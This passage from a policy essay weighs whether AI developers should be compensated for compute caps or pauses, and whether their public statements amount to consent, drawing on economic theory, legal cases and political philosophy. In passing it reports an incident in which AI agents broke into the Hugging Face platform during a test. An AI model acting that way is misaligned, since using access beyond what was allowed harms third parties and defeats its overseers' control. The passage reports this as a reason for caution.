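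Trading permits lowers the cost of the cap but is unlikely to make up for the whole loss. The three laboratories together lose 70, and permits mostly move money among them. They might recover some of the loss by charging customers more. In the early years of the European Union's carbon market, power companies received most of their permits free, still charged customers for the permits' market value, and made windfall profits. Developers could do this only if the cap made AI services scarcer. A cap on research alone might make those services more plentiful, because it frees chips to serve customers.

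If the government gives permits away in proportion to past compute, the companies that raced hardest get the most. If it auctions them, developers have to pay to do research that previously required no permit. An auction that raised 40 would leave A and B worse off, increasing the laboratories' joint loss from 70 to 110. It would also increase the public's gain from 100 to 140, and the government could use the proceeds to pay patients.

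Carbon permits also have the advantage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. But a developer that bought its rivals' compute permits could carry out a training run that none of them could have managed alone, so a compute permit system would need a separate limit on how much compute any one developer could use.

The government could also promise the losers a share of the profits from later AI. If there is a 75 per cent chance that somebody eventually builds safe AI worth 1,000, an 8 per cent share is worth 60 on average, which covers A's loss without a tax today. However, the share is worth nothing if the technology makes no profit or kills everyone.

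Shares in a rival's profits could also make racing less tempting. In Carlsmith's example, a developer that values its rival's safe success at more than a ninth of its own will hold back without enforcement, as long as the rival does too. Two purely self-interested laboratories would pass that threshold if each owned more than 10 per cent of the other's profits, because at 10 per cent each would keep 90 per cent of its own, and 10 is a ninth of 90. Competition authorities might object to rivals owning so much of each other.

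Ordinary people could hold such shares too. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes households that might lose income to advanced AI and can't insure against it, because founders and early investors own much of what would gain in value. AI agents wrote the paper to Chen's specification, apart from a preface and most of an appendix. In its example, a breakthrough has a 70 per cent chance of more than doubling a household's consumption and a 30 per cent chance of cutting it by a quarter. A very cautious household would give up 1 per cent of its consumption forever to block AI, even though the winners could afford to compensate it. If it could buy shares in the private companies that stand to gain, it would let AI go ahead.

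Chen warns in the preface that the paper's general result is incorrect as written, and holds only if the risk of extinction is left out. The example still works without that risk, but it depends on how cautious the household is. The household has a risk-aversion coefficient of 10, which means it would give up more than 4 per cent of its income to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent. With a coefficient of 4, which the paper uses elsewhere, it would accept the gamble in the example.

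The model is more useful for estimating the cost of compensating people later. Suppose AI multiplies output by ten but cuts the household's share of output to a twentieth of its original level, so the household's consumption halves. A 30 per cent tax on the owners of AI would raise the household's consumption to about 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted 27 per cent of the revenue. This works only if the government can still tax the owners by then, and it can't compensate people who have already died.

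### Why people misstate their gains and losses

The example so far assumes that everyone knows what A and B would lose, but in practice A knows much more about its own losses than the government does. If A can veto the cap, it can claim a loss of 90, the most that the winners could pay after giving B its 20. By the same reasoning, B can claim 50. Together they demand 140 when the winners gain only 110, so a worthwhile rule fails because both hold out for more than they would lose.

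*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) explains that people who gain from a change understate their gains to pay less, while people who lose exaggerate their losses to get more compensation. The main reason to be honest is that a lie might stop the change from happening.

Private information can prevent worthwhile deals even between two parties. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation. The valuations are independent, either party can refuse a deal it expects to lose by, and nobody can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one is worthwhile, unless an outsider puts in money.

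For example, suppose the public wants to buy A's restraint, and the public's gain and A's loss are each equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Under the best possible procedure, they reach a deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 25. They would not agree to a cap that gave the public a gain of 80 and A a loss of 60.

Larger groups do much worse. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent. Under mild further conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile change falls toward zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the change is worthwhile overall.

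A simple case shows why numbers matter. Suppose each patient loses either nothing or 100 from a delay, with equal probability, and only the patient knows which. The rest of society gains 80 per patient.

With two patients, society gains 160, so the delay is worthwhile unless both lose 100. The government offers 100 to a patient who reports a loss and 50 to one who doesn't, and it drops the rule if both report losses. A patient with nothing to lose gets 50 for reporting honestly. Lying would give that patient an even chance of getting 100 or nothing, which also averages 50. The patient therefore gains nothing on average by lying, and the government never pays more than 150 in total.

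With a million patients, the average loss is almost certain to be close to 50, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. But one false report now has almost no chance of blocking the rule, so every patient can safely claim a loss of 100. The government would then have to pay everyone 100, and it has only 80 per patient to spend.

Lehrer and Neeman find much the same for bargaining in which the outcome depends on what people report, not who they are. In large groups, either almost nothing changes or the process becomes coercive.

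American oil fields are a real case of this problem. Companies that drill into the same reservoir each have a reason to pump before their neighbours do, though they would do better by running the field as a single unit. There was general agreement about this, yet as late as 1975 as many as 60 per cent of the oil fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were not completely unified. Racing AI developers are in a similar position, since all of them would gain from restraint but each can hold out for a larger share of the gains.

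The many-person theorem depends heavily on people's values being independent. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) shows that a large group can make the right decision when people's losses tend to rise and fall together, because officials can use everyone else's reports to judge one person's claim. But the method is awkward because, in its simplest version, people with high losses get money only if everybody reports a high loss. Each of them is accepting a small chance of an enormous sum, which few patients would regard as compensation.

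### A few laboratories and billions of other people

There are few frontier developers, and their losses are closely linked because they all depend on demand for AI, the price of chips and the speed of research. A regulator that sees their accounts and compute records can compare each developer's claim with the others'. If one says that a cap would cost it three times as much per chip as it would cost its closest rival, the regulator can ask it to explain the difference.

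With so few companies, the government could also offer each one enough to cover the most it could lose. If it knows that A would lose at most 70 and B at most 35, it can satisfy both by offering those amounts, and the total of 105 is just under the gains of 110. This overpays A and B by a combined 25, but it doesn't depend on either company reporting its losses truthfully. Each additional company with a veto would add its own overpayment, and the total would soon exceed the gains.

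A legislature can avoid the problem by imposing the cap without giving developers a veto and paying each company a sum set by independent auditors. Developers would still exaggerate their losses, but they could no longer block the rule by doing so. They would be compensated but still coerced. Because A might never have agreed, the rule's justification to A would depend on whether the sum was fair.

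A standard payment is the only practical way to compensate billions of third parties, because nobody could negotiate with each of them, but it will be the wrong amount for most. Paying each of the million patients 50 would leave half of them 50 better off and half 50 worse off. Even if the government spent the whole 80 on each patient, half would still be 20 short. The payments make the rule easier to defend to those who lose, but officials could not honestly tell them that they had lost nothing.

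### Losses that money cannot repair

A patient who dies during a delay can't receive compensation afterwards, so the government would have to pay in advance for the extra risk. A year's delay that cuts AI risk from 20 to 18 per cent lowers the seriously ill patient's chance of reaching a safe launch by 6.2 percentage points. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes that loss worth $620,000. Compensating a million such patients would cost $620 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of America's annual GDP.

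A rich country could pay that, but the money probably would not make up for the loss. The $10 million figure comes largely from people's choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a slightly more dangerous job. Those people expect to live to spend the money. Someone with a year to live may have little use for $620,000 and might not accept any sum for a lower chance of survival. Paying the patient's family may matter a great deal to the patient, but it is not a substitute for more life.

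Officials also can't tell which patients an earlier launch would have saved. They would have to either pay everyone with a serious illness, including many whom no new treatment could have reached in time, or use a rough rule that would miss people who lost a real chance.

Medical help would come closer than cash to making up for what these patients lose. A government could spend the money on faster clinical trials, wider access to experimental drugs, and medical research with existing AI models. This might save some of the people the delay puts at risk, although the government could not promise to save any particular one.

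Cash compensates shareholders much better, because their loss is financial. The people who are easiest to compensate are therefore among those with the least serious losses. A legislature would have its priorities backwards if it paid developers in full and patients nothing because only the developers could prove a financial loss.

### Nozick on people who may not take risks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that when we forbid people to do something that only might harm others, we must compensate them for the disadvantage. His example is a man with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. He might never have had an accident, but he has to give up driving to make everyone else safer. The people made safer owe him compensation, perhaps the price of taxis.

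Nozick limited the principle in ways that leave developers with little, although it seems to favour them because a training run only might cause a catastrophe. It covers ordinary activities that play an important part in people's lives, such as driving. Someone who enjoys playing Russian roulette on strangers is owed nothing for having to stop. Training a frontier model is less pointless than that, but it isn't a normal part of life, and only a handful of companies do it.

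Nozick also required payment only for disadvantage compared with a normal person's situation, which may be much less than the full loss. The man with epilepsy can claim his taxi fares, but not the income he hoped to earn as a racing driver. Suppose laboratory A loses 60, of which 55 is a lost chance to dominate the market and 5 is hardship for staff who lose their jobs. On this view the public might owe A's staff 5 and its shareholders nothing, because a company that can still sell its existing models is no worse off than most companies.

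Nozick thought that someone who plans an unwelcome project only so that others will pay him to abandon it has no claim to the price he could get them to pay. A company that announced a dangerous training run in the hope of compensation would likewise have no claim to that price.

The principle is too narrow here because it covers only the people whom a rule forbids to act. The patient who waits longer for a treatment was not planning to do anything risky, so the principle gives that patient no claim. Nozick admitted that he was uncomfortable relying on a principle whose details he had not fully worked out. The principle is a reasonable guide to what a legislature owes an engineer who loses her livelihood, but it does not fully settle who deserves payment.

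### A building moratorium at Lake Tahoe

American courts have had to decide whether a temporary ban requires compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In the 1980s, a regional agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it drew up a plan to protect the water. Those who sued included about 400 people who had bought empty lots, mostly to build a family home.

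The owners lost six to three in the US Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). They had asked for a rule that any ban on all economic use of land, however short, automatically counts as a taking. The majority rejected that rule. It held that the answer to whether a moratorium is a taking is "neither 'yes, always' nor 'no, never'", and that courts must look at the circumstances, including how long the ban lasts and what owners could reasonably have expected when they invested. The majority accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

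One of its reasons applies directly to a pause in AI development. If officials had to compensate everyone for each month of a moratorium, they might rush their work or give up moratoriums altogether. Owners would then hurry to build before a plan was ready. A regulator designing safety tests for frontier models could face the same pressure.

The majority's observation that land recovers its value once a ban ends applies less well to AI. A trial court had heard that owners around the lake typically waited 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year, and a laboratory that loses its lead during a pause may never get it back. The majority also thought that a temporary ban on a whole area was less likely to single out a few owners, which is less reassuring when a rule binds only a handful of developers.

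Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, argued that the agency had kept the owners from using their land for almost six years. After the moratorium ended in 1984, a court order blocked building until 1987, when a new plan replaced it, and he held the agency responsible because the order enforced the agency's own environmental rules. He thought that, to an owner, this was no different from the government taking a lease on the land, and the government had paid for such leases during the Second World War. His argument would be stronger against a pause that officials kept renewing than against a single 60-day waiting period. It would be weaker against SB 27, because a developer could still use its chips to serve customers.

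### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is a closer precedent. It also restricted a few large companies to protect everyone from a small chance of disaster. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each station could produce before closing. In late 2010 a new government raised the caps enough to keep the stations open for an average of 12 more years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the extension and set final closing dates, the last in 2022.

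E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law, and most of it survived. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) held that the law restricted how the companies could use their property but did not expropriate it, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired it. Such a restriction still had to be proportionate, and it could require compensation.

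The court then treated the companies' losses differently depending on how each arose. Its summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), explains that parliament could cancel the 12-year extension without compensating the companies. The extension was a political decision that the companies had done nothing to earn, and they had only a few months to adapt to it.

The 2002 allowances were different, because parliament had granted them to make up for the original phase-out and had encouraged the companies to rely on them. RWE and Vattenfall could not use all of theirs before the new closing dates, so the state had to provide a remedy. It also had to provide one for companies that had invested in their stations during the few months when the extension was in force. The court did not require the remedy to be in cash, and noted that parliament could have avoided unused allowances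 by staggering the closing dates differently.

Parliament first attempted a remedy in 2018, offering up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The court found this remedy inadequate in 2020, and the government and the companies settled in March 2021. The Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021) contains the contract, including the sums.

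| Company | For unusable electricity (€ million) | For devalued investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including an international arbitration claim by Vattenfall, and gave up the right to bring new ones. The environment minister, Svenja Schulze, said the price was "significantly lower than the energy suppliers' original demands", as Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* reports. Her remark fits the theory that losers with private information ask for too much, though a minister has reason to present a settlement as a bargain.

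The contract also records a deadlock of the kind Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. E.ON's nuclear subsidiary would pay no more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour for some of Vattenfall's unused allowance, and Vattenfall would accept no less. They traded at that price, and the state added €19.30, bringing Vattenfall's total to the €33.22 it received for the electricity it could not use. This outside money made the deal acceptable, although a court had already ruled that Vattenfall must have a remedy.

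The case shows that a government can close a risky business and pay for part of the loss without losing control of the policy. The companies never had a veto, and the closing dates stayed in place while the parties argued about compensation. But it took ten years to settle with four companies, even though their output was easy to measure in megawatt-hours. A laboratory's lost lead is much harder to value, and a small developer might not survive ten years of litigation.

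By the German court's reasoning, a developer would have little claim to the profits it hoped to make from ever larger training runs, because no law had promised them. Its claim would be much stronger if it had relied on the rules. Suppose a legislature capped research at 40 per cent of a company's compute, the company bought chips to fit its research within that limit, and a year later the legislature cut the cap to 20 per cent. The company could fairly ask for time to adjust, or for compensation for those chips. The compensation would have to exclude whatever the company could earn by using the chips to serve customers, whereas the owner of a closed reactor has no such alternative use for it.

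## Whether developers have consented, and what their consent would prove

A developer that had agreed to a rule in advance would have little ground to complain when the state enforced it, even if the rule left it worse off and uncompensated. In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories said publicly that AI development should go more slowly, and more than a thousand of their employees asked the American government to help make that possible. If those statements amount to consent, the state can answer these companies' complaints without measuring their gains and losses.

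### What the developers endorsed in 2026

The employees' letter appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count on the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

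The signers wanted the means to slow down later, not to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". In the signers' personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Ilya Sutskever, who runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. Someone with Sutskever's view could sign the letter and still oppose SB 27.

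On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

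Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied favourably that day. Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

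| Date in 2026 | Who | What they supported | Limit on development they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 July | 1,386 employees | Tools for pacing AI | None yet |
| 12 September | Amodei | Embedded evaluators and coordinated limits on the rate of progress | Limits in principle, with no figure |
| 12 September | Altman | A federal framework of safety requirements | None named |
| 12 September | Hassabis and Musk | Amodei's proposals in general | None named |
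| 29 September | Six companies | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| 30 November | Amodei | A law with five elements | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next |

Only the November essay comes close to a rule a court could enforce. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the essay's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

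Other people in the industry had already objected to rules of this kind. Barnett, of the start-up Mechanize, opposes legal delays altogether. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another of its main donors. The group says it wants a single national framework, so when a company's leaders support "a federal framework", they may mean one that regulates AI lightly.

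### Asking for a rule and agreeing to one

Developers cannot yet consent to SB 27's compute cap or deployment lag, because the bill does not yet have a figure for either. A developer that wants the government to slow everyone down may still reject a cap of 40 per cent, just as someone who wants higher taxes may reject a particular tax. Amodei asked for a waiting period, but not for a compute cap or a general pause.

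Politicians can easily read too much into such requests. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026) backs the employees' letter and also calls for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the letter's signers had not requested. Axios reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. Its mild wording therefore probably shows roughly how far OpenAI was willing to go in July.

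Schelling's hockey players gave much better evidence of consent because they voted in secret on a definite rule. An official could ask each laboratory in confidence whether it would accept a 60-day wait if four named rivals had to wait too. A yes would be stronger evidence than any number of public replies, since a chief executive who publicly answers a rival's essay on safety has every reason to look responsible.

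A chief executive's post on social media is not a decision by the board, and the next chief executive can abandon the position. The losses from a waiting period would fall mainly on shareholders, most of whom have said nothing. Anthropic's newer shareholders are a partial exception. The company was still preparing its public offering when Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei's essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, five days after the essay appeared, so people who bought at the offering could have read that the company wanted to slow down and wanted the law to slow its rivals. They can't claim to be surprised by such a law, but knowing that it might come isn't the same as agreeing to bear its cost.

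An engineer who signed the employees' letter would seem inconsistent if they objected to every limit, but a colleague who did not sign has conceded nothing. Likewise, OpenAI's acceptance of a rule gives a start-up that has just crossed SB 27's $1 billion threshold no reason to accept it.

Suppose the boards of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each resolved to accept a 60-day wait as long as the other two had to observe it. Enforcing the rule against any of the three would then be much like enforcing a contract, and a board that later regretted its decision would have little reason to complain. The resolutions would prove less if the companies had passed them only to avoid a moratorium such as SB 11. Whether that pressure undermines their consent depends on whether the legislature would have had the right to impose the moratorium, so anyone relying on the consent would first have to justify the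 harsher law.

Even free and specific consent would not show that the rule was wise, or fair to a patient waiting for a treatment. If legislators could impose only what developers accepted, developers would decide what the rule said. Karpf raises a similar objection in his main complaint about the September essay, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

### Why the companies cannot simply sign a contract

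We usually doubt people who say they want to be bound but never sign anything. The laboratories have an excuse, though, because a contract to pause together might be illegal.

In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind the three strongest state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing AI development. Two weeks later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make those products. They argue that Amodei's essay and the replies to it formed an unlawful agreement to slow down, and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

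The Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between competitors, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

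The rule of reason might not protect it either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Laboratories would have to argue that competition is too dangerous in their industry, which is nearly the argument the engineers lost. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. Few company lawyers would want to rely on that, because a losing defendant pays three times the damages.

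The companies' legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. If each decides alone whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that the others will stop. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct contract between the companies, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A direct contract with inspections and penalties carries the most legal risk, and the terms that would make it work would also prove its existence in court.

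Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, as it already exempts companies that share information about cyberattacks, an example Lawfare suggests copying. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also state which arrangements they would tolerate. The agencies had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until 2024, and they can still answer a company's question about a particular plan. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to an exemption, and one warned that industries have long restricted competition in the name of safety. Guidance would protect companies less than an exemption, because it doesn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

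An exemption looks unlikely for now. The companies have asked for a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration thinks they want protection from rivals. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

A statute imposing the pause would remove most of the difficulty, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with anyone. Even the subscribers who sued say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

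We therefore can't infer much from the missing contract about whether the laboratories are willing. They also have a legal reason to be vague, because the more precise their public replies to one another become, the more they look like the agreement that the plaintiffs allege. But since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), American courts have let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that restrains trade. The laboratories could therefore jointly ask Congress for a 60-day waiting period, in identical words, and that request would be far better evidence of consent than anything they published in September.

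### Consent by conduct

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) distinguish explicit consent from two weaker kinds. People give tacit consent through their actions, while hypothetical consent is what they would agree to under fair conditions.

John Locke held in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws. By this reasoning, a laboratory that hires in San Francisco and uses California's courts has tacitly consented to whatever laws California enacts.

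David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep, and who doesn't consent to the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea.

A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can move its headquarters, unlike Hume's poor peasant, who could not afford to leave his country. Some companies have left California over taxes. Locke's argument that people consent to a government by staying in its territory is therefore stronger for companies than for the people he had in mind, but it is still not very strong. If SB 27 covers any company that sells to Californians, a developer that wants to escape the law must give up about 39 million potential customers as well as move its office. A worldwide treaty would leave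 no country to move to, so staying would no more show consent than it does for Hume's man who is carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons sets out the conditions silence must meet to count as consent. His example is a chairman who announces a change to a meeting and asks for objections. Those who say nothing have agreed, because they knew he was asking, had time to speak, and had little to lose by objecting. A developer that opened an office in 2021 had not been asked about compute caps. One that first trains a model above 10^25 FLOP after SB 27 passes comes closer to consenting, since it would know the rule and could stay below that threshold. But the legislature would have attached the condition to something the developer was previously free to do, and whether the legislature may do that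 is the point in dispute.

### What developers would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent seems better suited to a race. In Carlsmith's race, a leader that is 95 per cent sure of winning and places no value on its rival's success does slightly better without the rule, so it refuses. Its rival expects only 0.025 from the race, so it accepts. If each had to decide before learning which of the two it would be, each would expect 0.25 from the race and 0.45 from restraint, and both would agree to the rule. Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, to work out which basic institutions are fair.

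Ronald Dworkin objected in "The Original Position" (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its worth, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have done so on Monday. Similarly, the leading laboratory would have accepted the rule before it knew who would lead, but nobody asked it then. By Dworkin's argument, the fact that it would have agreed does not bind it now that it knows it is ahead.

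Dworkin thought that such thought experiments had some use. If the leader would have agreed to the rule before it knew its position, that may point to a reason for the rule, perhaps that a company should not impose a danger just because it is ahead. But that reason then has to justify the rule, and the leader's hypothetical consent adds nothing to it.

The thought experiment also depends on what the developers are allowed to know. If they forget their place in the race but keep their own estimates of the risk, a sceptic may still refuse to consent. If they forget those estimates too, whoever runs the experiment must choose replacements, and that choice may determine whether the developers consent.

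### Benefiting from other people's restraint

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI observed a 60-day wait while a fourth laboratory did not. The fourth would enjoy a safer world and also gain ground on the other three. Many people would call its conduct unfair, even though it never agreed to wait.

H. L. A. Hart argued in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955) that when people limit their own freedom under common rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. In 1964 Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which binds a person only if the arrangement is just and the person has accepted its benefits.

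In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick answers with the example of a neighbourhood whose residents take turns spending a day broadcasting music and stories over a public address system. One resident never asked for the broadcasts but has sometimes opened his window and enjoyed them. Nozick thinks he may decline when his day comes, because otherwise any group could put people in its debt by giving them things they did not request. The fourth laboratory could likewise argue that it never asked for its rivals' restraint and so need not restrain itself in return.

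The philosopher George Klosko has argued that the duty holds for benefits that nearly everyone needs whatever else they want, and his standard case is national defence. People can't choose whether to receive protection from invasion, but it would be strange to say they didn't want it. Protection from an AI catastrophe is more like defence than like music. But the sceptical developer, who also wants to survive, denies that her rivals' waiting makes her any safer. If she is right, her only benefit is a market advantage. That advantage may be enough to make her conduct unfair, but it supports a smaller obligation than saving her life would.

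Fair play also requires an existing practice. Anthropic waits 14 days by its own choice, and a company can't create duties for its competitors by adopting a policy on its own. The six signatories of the White House accord share an arrangement, so each can fairly expect the others to carry out the audits they promised. But the accord does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

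The duty could therefore help to justify extending a working limit to the last company that refuses it, but it can't justify the first limit. It also assumes that the burdens are fairly shared, so a small laboratory would have a good objection to a cap that burdens it proportionally more than a large laboratory.

### Agreeing to how rules are made

People can accept a decision they voted against because they accept the way it was made. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put this idea in economic terms in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined people choosing a voting rule for decisions they can't yet foresee. If a few members can decide for everyone, their decisions will often harm the others. Requiring more votes reduces that harm, but agreement takes longer, and near unanimity each member can hold out for better terms. The best voting rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm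 and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

Suppose five developers must choose how many votes it will take to pass a rule binding all of them. The numbers are invented.

| Votes needed | Cost of decisions imposed on a member | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Here all five developers should prefer a rule that needs four votes, although each knows that it will sometimes be outvoted. Requiring unanimity would prevent that, but it is the worst of the five options. If the developers keep racing while they bargain, delay raises the cost of reaching agreement. Doubling that cost brings the totals for one through five votes to 52, 36, 30, 36 and 120, so a three-vote rule would be best.

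The calculation counts only the burdens on those who choose the voting rule. Five developers choosing it would leave out the harm their decisions do to everybody else, which is a reason to let a legislature choose instead. American legislatures also use different voting thresholds. SB 27 needs ordinary majorities and the governor's signature. A federal law that the president opposed would need two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to keep federal AI regulation light.

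But developers never agreed to the constitution of California or of the United States. Buchanan and Tullock wanted unanimous agreement when people choose the voting rule, and no country has had it, so Dworkin's objection applies again. Lobbying isn't consent either. A company that testifies against a bill may only be defending itself, and the bill would bind it even if it didn't testify. Its complaint is weaker if it has gained from the same procedure. A laboratory that asks Congress for export controls on its Chinese rivals can't easily say that Congress has no authority over the pace of the laboratory's own research.

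### Whether voters can authorise what developers refuse

Most laws bind people who never consented to them. In place of consent, democratic theory offers a procedure in which everyone has an equal vote, the losers can campaign to reverse the decision, and courts protect them in the meantime. When a developer loses under these conditions, its owners and employees have at least been treated as equals.

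In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signers made public support a condition for lifting the ban but did not say how much support the ban itself would need, although a halt lasting decades would also change the lives of people who had no part in choosing it.

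Polls suggest that the support exists, at least in America. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never be built. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for the ban, but a Gallup survey earlier in 2025 also found support for regulation, with 80 per cent wanting to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Both surveys came before the events of summer 2026, which are more likely to have raised support than lowered it.

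These answers have the same weakness as the laboratories' statements. People said they liked the idea of a limit, but nobody showed them a 40 per cent compute cap or told them that it might delay a treatment for their father. The phrase "until proven safe" also suggests that caution has no drawbacks. A referendum or an election about a particular bill would test opinion much better. Even then, a majority vote of any size would settle who may decide, and the legislature would still have to give reasons to the people who lose.

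About one American in nine lives in California, but a vote there would authorise SB 27 to slow models that people use all over the world. A Chinese company whose models Californians use could be bound by a law that none of its staff could vote on. China's government might sign the draft treaty, but DeepSeek would have no more say than Anthropic, and Chinese citizens could not vote out the leaders who signed.

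Some democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Decisions about advanced AI affect almost everyone alive, and no institution can hold a vote that large. If a pause needed the worldwide majority that Häggström would require for launching superintelligence, it could not begin, and development would continue without that majority's approval. People abroad would have no vote on a pause, but they have no vote on development today either.

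A legislature that gives foreigners no vote can still take evidence from foreign governments and companies before it sets a limit, apply the same terms to foreign developers as to its own, and let other countries join any treaty on equal conditions. A patient in Nairobi who is harmed by the delay would still have had no part in the decision, and would be owed a reason that doesn't depend on having agreed to the limit.

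## Whether developers may be stopped from endangering people who have not agreed

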